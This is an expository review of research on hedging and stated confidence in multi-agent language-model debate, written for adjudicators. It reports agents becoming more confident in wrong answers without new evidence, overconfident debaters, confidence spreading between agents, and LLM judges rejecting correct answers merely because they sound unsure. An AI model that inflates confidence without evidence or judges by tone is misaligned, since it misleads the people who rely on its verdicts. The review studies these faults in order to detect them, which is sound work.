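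Counting hedges also treats them all alike. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) distinguishes hedges tied to evidence from "performed hesitancy", which expresses uncertainty without giving a basis for it. The study compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' essays had 0.114 markers of performed hesitancy per sentence, compared with 0.057 for experts and 0.058 for the other writers. Hedges tied to evidence were almost as common in the models' essays (0.242 per sentence) as in the experts' (0.283). Performed hesitancy therefore made up about a third of the models' hedges and a sixth of the experts'. The models also ended 24.0% of their essays with the question left open, compared with 2.7% for experts.

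A language model labelled the hedges, and Bakhshi did not systematically compare its labels with human ones. The prompt also told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, an instruction the human writers didn't get. Bakhshi thinks this reduced performed hesitancy, but the instruction could just as well have increased it. The distinction is still useful to an adjudicator, because a hedge like "I couldn't find a source for the date" identifies something to check, unlike "this is a complex issue".

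### What a hedge means to the model that writes it

A model might use hedges differently from people and still use them consistently. If a model always used "perhaps" when its confidence was fairly high, an adjudicator could learn to read the word that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for such consistency in 13 models with 11 sets of questions.

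Liu and Cohan told each model to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when unsure. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then picked out the hedges and put them in a standard form. In a check of 300 sentences against human labels, it found every hedge, and 97% of those it reported were real. They kept only the hedges that a model had used at least ten times, and treated the absence of a hedge as a separate category.

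To measure how sure a model was of a sentence, they asked it the same question $K$ more times and had a judge model count the answers that contradicted the sentence:

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{\text{contradicting answers}}{K}.$$

If a model writes "Hymenaeus is probably the god of marriage" and three of ten further answers contradict it, its confidence in that sentence is 0.7. The model's average confidence across all the sentences in which it used "probably" is what the word means for that model on that set of questions.

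These meanings were fairly stable for new questions from the same set. The average error in predicting a sentence's confidence from its hedge was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the researchers applied meanings from one set to another, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a word that accompanied 80% confidence on one subject could accompany 55% on another.

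Different hedges also expressed similar average confidence, although confidence in individual sentences generally covered the whole scale from 0 to 1. Most models seemed to rank their hedges in much the same order from one set of questions to the next. But leaving out sentences without hedges reduced the correlation between rankings from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adjudicator can therefore learn something from whether one of these models hedged, but little from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

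Liu and Cohan tried a prompt telling four models that they had good access to their own uncertainty, but the meanings of different hedges moved even closer together in all four.

This evidence comes from single models instructed to hedge when unsure, and debating agents usually don't have such instructions. It also measures whether a model agrees with itself, so a model that makes the self-consistent errors described by Tan and colleagues would score as fully confident, and by this measure its answers would need no hedging.

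### Do hedged arguments turn out wrong more often?

The closest test in an actual debate comes from Ji, who scored 3,000 arguments by the panel of GPT-5.5 agents for hedging and seven other qualities. The correlation between hedging and being right was −0.027, too small to distinguish from zero. With that many arguments, the true correlation is unlikely to be much stronger than −0.06, which would explain less than half a percent of the variation in correctness. Agents that hedged also did not report noticeably lower numerical confidence (correlation −0.011).

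Other qualities were slightly more predictive, though none had a correlation stronger than 0.21, positive or negative. Arguments that added more new material were right less often, perhaps because agents had more to say about difficult claims.

Ji does not explain how the hedging score worked, and all the arguments came from one model reading supplied documents. The result concerns single arguments, and nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether hedging in a discussion predicts that the group's unanimous verdict is wrong.

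### Token probabilities and AUROC

Confidence can also be a number. Some systems ask each agent how sure it is. Others read the probabilities a model assigns to each token as it writes, which show how likely the chosen wording was compared with the alternatives. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities.

Researchers often measure how well such numbers detect mistakes by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Tan and colleagues scored their error detectors this way. If a detector gives every answer a suspicion score $s$, then for one wrong and one right answer chosen at random,

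$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{wrong}} = s_{\text{right}}).$$

A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 raises many false alarms when mistakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the scores for wrong and right answers follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold low enough to catch 80 of the wrong answers would also flag about 330 right ones. With an AUROC of 0.6, it would flag about 620. Such a detector can be used to choose which answers to check again, but its score alone shouldn't be grounds for rejecting an answer.

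When a system uses token probabilities, those of the first few tokens may be the most informative. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, studied debates about how to grade student essays. They found that confidence in the first few tokens predicted especially well how highly a model judge rated the reasoning. The essays have no answer key, so this doesn't show that confident reasoning was more often right.

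In Ji's panel, agents' stated confidence only weakly predicted whether their verdicts were correct, with an AUROC of 0.535 before they read one another's arguments and 0.606 afterwards. Agents that reported between 60% and 70% confidence were right 62.9% of the time, while those that reported at least 90% were right only about 58%. An agent's confidence in the second round correlated much more strongly with its earlier confidence (0.69) than with the truth (0.10).

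### Stated doubt behind a unanimous vote

Stated confidence was much more useful in *From Debate to Decision*, where Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B debated multiple-choice questions with ten options. In every round, each agent gave a probability for every option, and a program averaged the three agents' probabilities. Agents can all vote for the same option while one still gives another option a 30% chance, and the average reflects that doubt.

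The researchers used half of the questions to set a cut-off for each subject, chosen so that the right answer's average probability would exceed it about 95% of the time. On the other half, the program kept every option above the cut-off and referred the question to a person if more than one remained. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees how often the right answer will be among the options kept, provided that new questions resemble those used to set the cut-off. It doesn't guarantee that the option is right when only one remains.

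After the last round, the agents were unanimous on 4,020 of the 4,158 test questions, and 586 of those verdicts were wrong. The table shows how many unanimous verdicts the program flagged because more than one option remained.

| Subject | Wrong verdicts flagged | Right verdicts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Chemistry | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Psychology | 91.2% | 43.3% |
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |
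| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| All eight subjects | 81.9% | 31.9% |

Accepting only the verdicts that the program didn't flag would have cut the error rate among unanimous verdicts from 14.6% to about 4.3%, but it would also have led to about 1,100 unnecessary referrals. A much simpler rule, flagging every verdict whose average probability was below 95%, did about as well. It caught 79.4% of the wrong verdicts and also flagged 26.8% of the right ones. As a yes-or-no test, that rule has an AUROC of 0.76.

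Results varied widely by subject, which the overall figures don't show. In physics and chemistry, low confidence was a good indicator of a wrong verdict. In law, the program flagged nearly every verdict, so its flags did almost nothing to separate wrong verdicts from right ones. In mathematics, it missed 31 of the 35 wrong verdicts because the agents confidently agreed on them.

Two differences may explain why stated confidence did better here than in Ji's panel. The agents were three different models, so their uncertainty was less likely to overlap, and they had to divide their confidence among ten options instead of giving one number for their own verdict. No experiment has separated these effects.

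### Confidence that rises without evidence

The cut-offs in the same experiment also show that, on most subjects, discussion made the agents more confident in their worst mistakes. On the 5% of law questions where they did worst, the agents assigned the right answer an average probability below 2.0% before any discussion and below 0.3% after the last round. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the equivalent cut-off fell from 7.7% to 1.0%. In mathematics it hardly changed. The agents had no search tool, so only one another's arguments could have justified the added confidence.

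Opposing advocates also become more confident as they debate. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) asked debaters to estimate their chance of winning at each stage. When different models debated each other, the average estimate rose from 72.9% in the opening to 83.3% at the close. The two chances should add up to 100%, so an average above 50% means the debaters were overconfident from the start. When copies of one model debated each other, the average rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Copies told that their chances were equal still ended at 57.1%. A debater that faces a strong opposing case should sometimes lower its estimate, but on average these debaters raised theirs.

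Confidence can also spread from one agent to another. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect and reported their confidence. They changed their answers more often when the opponent was more confident, and were then often surer of the new answer than the opponent had been. The models were told to be confident, and confident arguments may also have been better ones, so the experiment doesn't show that stated confidence itself persuaded them. Some debate designs explicitly encourage this influence. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), for example, prompts debaters to pay special attention to one another's confidence scores. That makes sense only if the scores track accuracy, as they did after the training that Zhu and colleagues used.

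### Adjudicators that punish hedging

An adjudicator can also reject a correct answer because it sounds unsure. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" to answers without changing their content. The judges saw the question and the reference answer, so they could check the content without considering the tone. The table shows two judges' results on 1,000 GPT-4 answers, 844 of which were correct.

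| Judge and wording | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, plain | 95.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, confident | 90.1% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, hedged | 47.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, plain | 94.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3-70B, confident | 94.4% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3-70B, hedged | 91.8% | 76.2% |

Hedging made both judges reject more answers, whether right or wrong. Because most of the answers were right, the smaller judge's overall accuracy fell from 87.5% to about 54%. The larger judge changed much less. GPT-4o was also sensitive to the added phrases, whereas human judges ruled on the content. In a further test, hedging a stronger model's answers made judges switch to a weaker model's answer in over 30% of cases.

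These judges are several generations old, and the effect was smaller on the larger Llama, so current models may do better. Anyone choosing a judge can easily repeat the test by adding and removing hedges in transcripts with known verdicts and counting how many rulings change.

An adjudicator without a reference answer has more reason to consider tone, since a hedge might reflect real doubt. But Ji's result gives it little reason to do so when all the agents are copies of one model. If the adjudicator penalised hedges, advocates trained to win before it would also learn to leave out their doubts, and the transcript would lose whatever information the hedges had contained.

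### Following a doubt through a transcript

Changes in hedging are more informative than the number of hedges, because an adjudicator can look for the cause of a change. In the following invented exchange, three agents without documents discuss the claim that a small town's bridge opened in 1931.

| Agent | Opening answer | Answer after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A | True. The railway seems to have reached the town in 1931, so the bridge probably opened then. | True. The bridge opened in 1931, when the railway arrived. |
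| B | False. It was possibly 1934, though local records may be incomplete. | True. The arrival of the railway settles the date. |
| C | True. It was likely 1931, though local records may be incomplete. | True. All the evidence points to 1931. |

The final answers are unanimous and contain no hedges, but no agent has produced a record of the railway or the bridge. Agent A changed "seems to have reached" to "arrived" without any new evidence, and Agent B then treated the date as settled. If, between rounds, Agent A had found a newspaper report of the opening, it could reasonably have dropped "probably". An adjudicator should therefore find the message in which a hedge disappears and check whether it contains a document, a calculation or an answer to an objection. Doubt often disappears, since Batra and colleagues found that nearly all groups became unanimous if they talked for long enough.

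Agents B and C also gave the same warning about local records before they had read each other's answers. Copies of one model may attach that warning to any question about local history, so finding it in two answers is no stronger evidence than finding it in one. The adjudicator can test for this habit by asking a new copy about a well-documented bridge. If the new copy gives the same warning, the warning is little evidence about this claim. Otherwise, the agents may have noticed a real gap in what they know.

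The verdict is also firmer than the premise it rests on. Let $R$ be the premise that the railway arrived in 1931 and $B$ the claim about the bridge. Then

$$P(B) = P(B \mid R)\,P(R) + P(B \mid \text{not } R)\,P(\text{not } R).$$

Suppose "seems" means that Agent A gives the premise a 70% chance. If the bridge has a 90% chance of dating from 1931 when the premise is true and a 30% chance when it is false, the claim has a probability of

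$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.72.$$

Only evidence about the railway or the bridge can raise that figure, not three agents repeating the premise. The adjudicator should ask Agent A where the railway date came from, and rule "not enough evidence" if it has no source.
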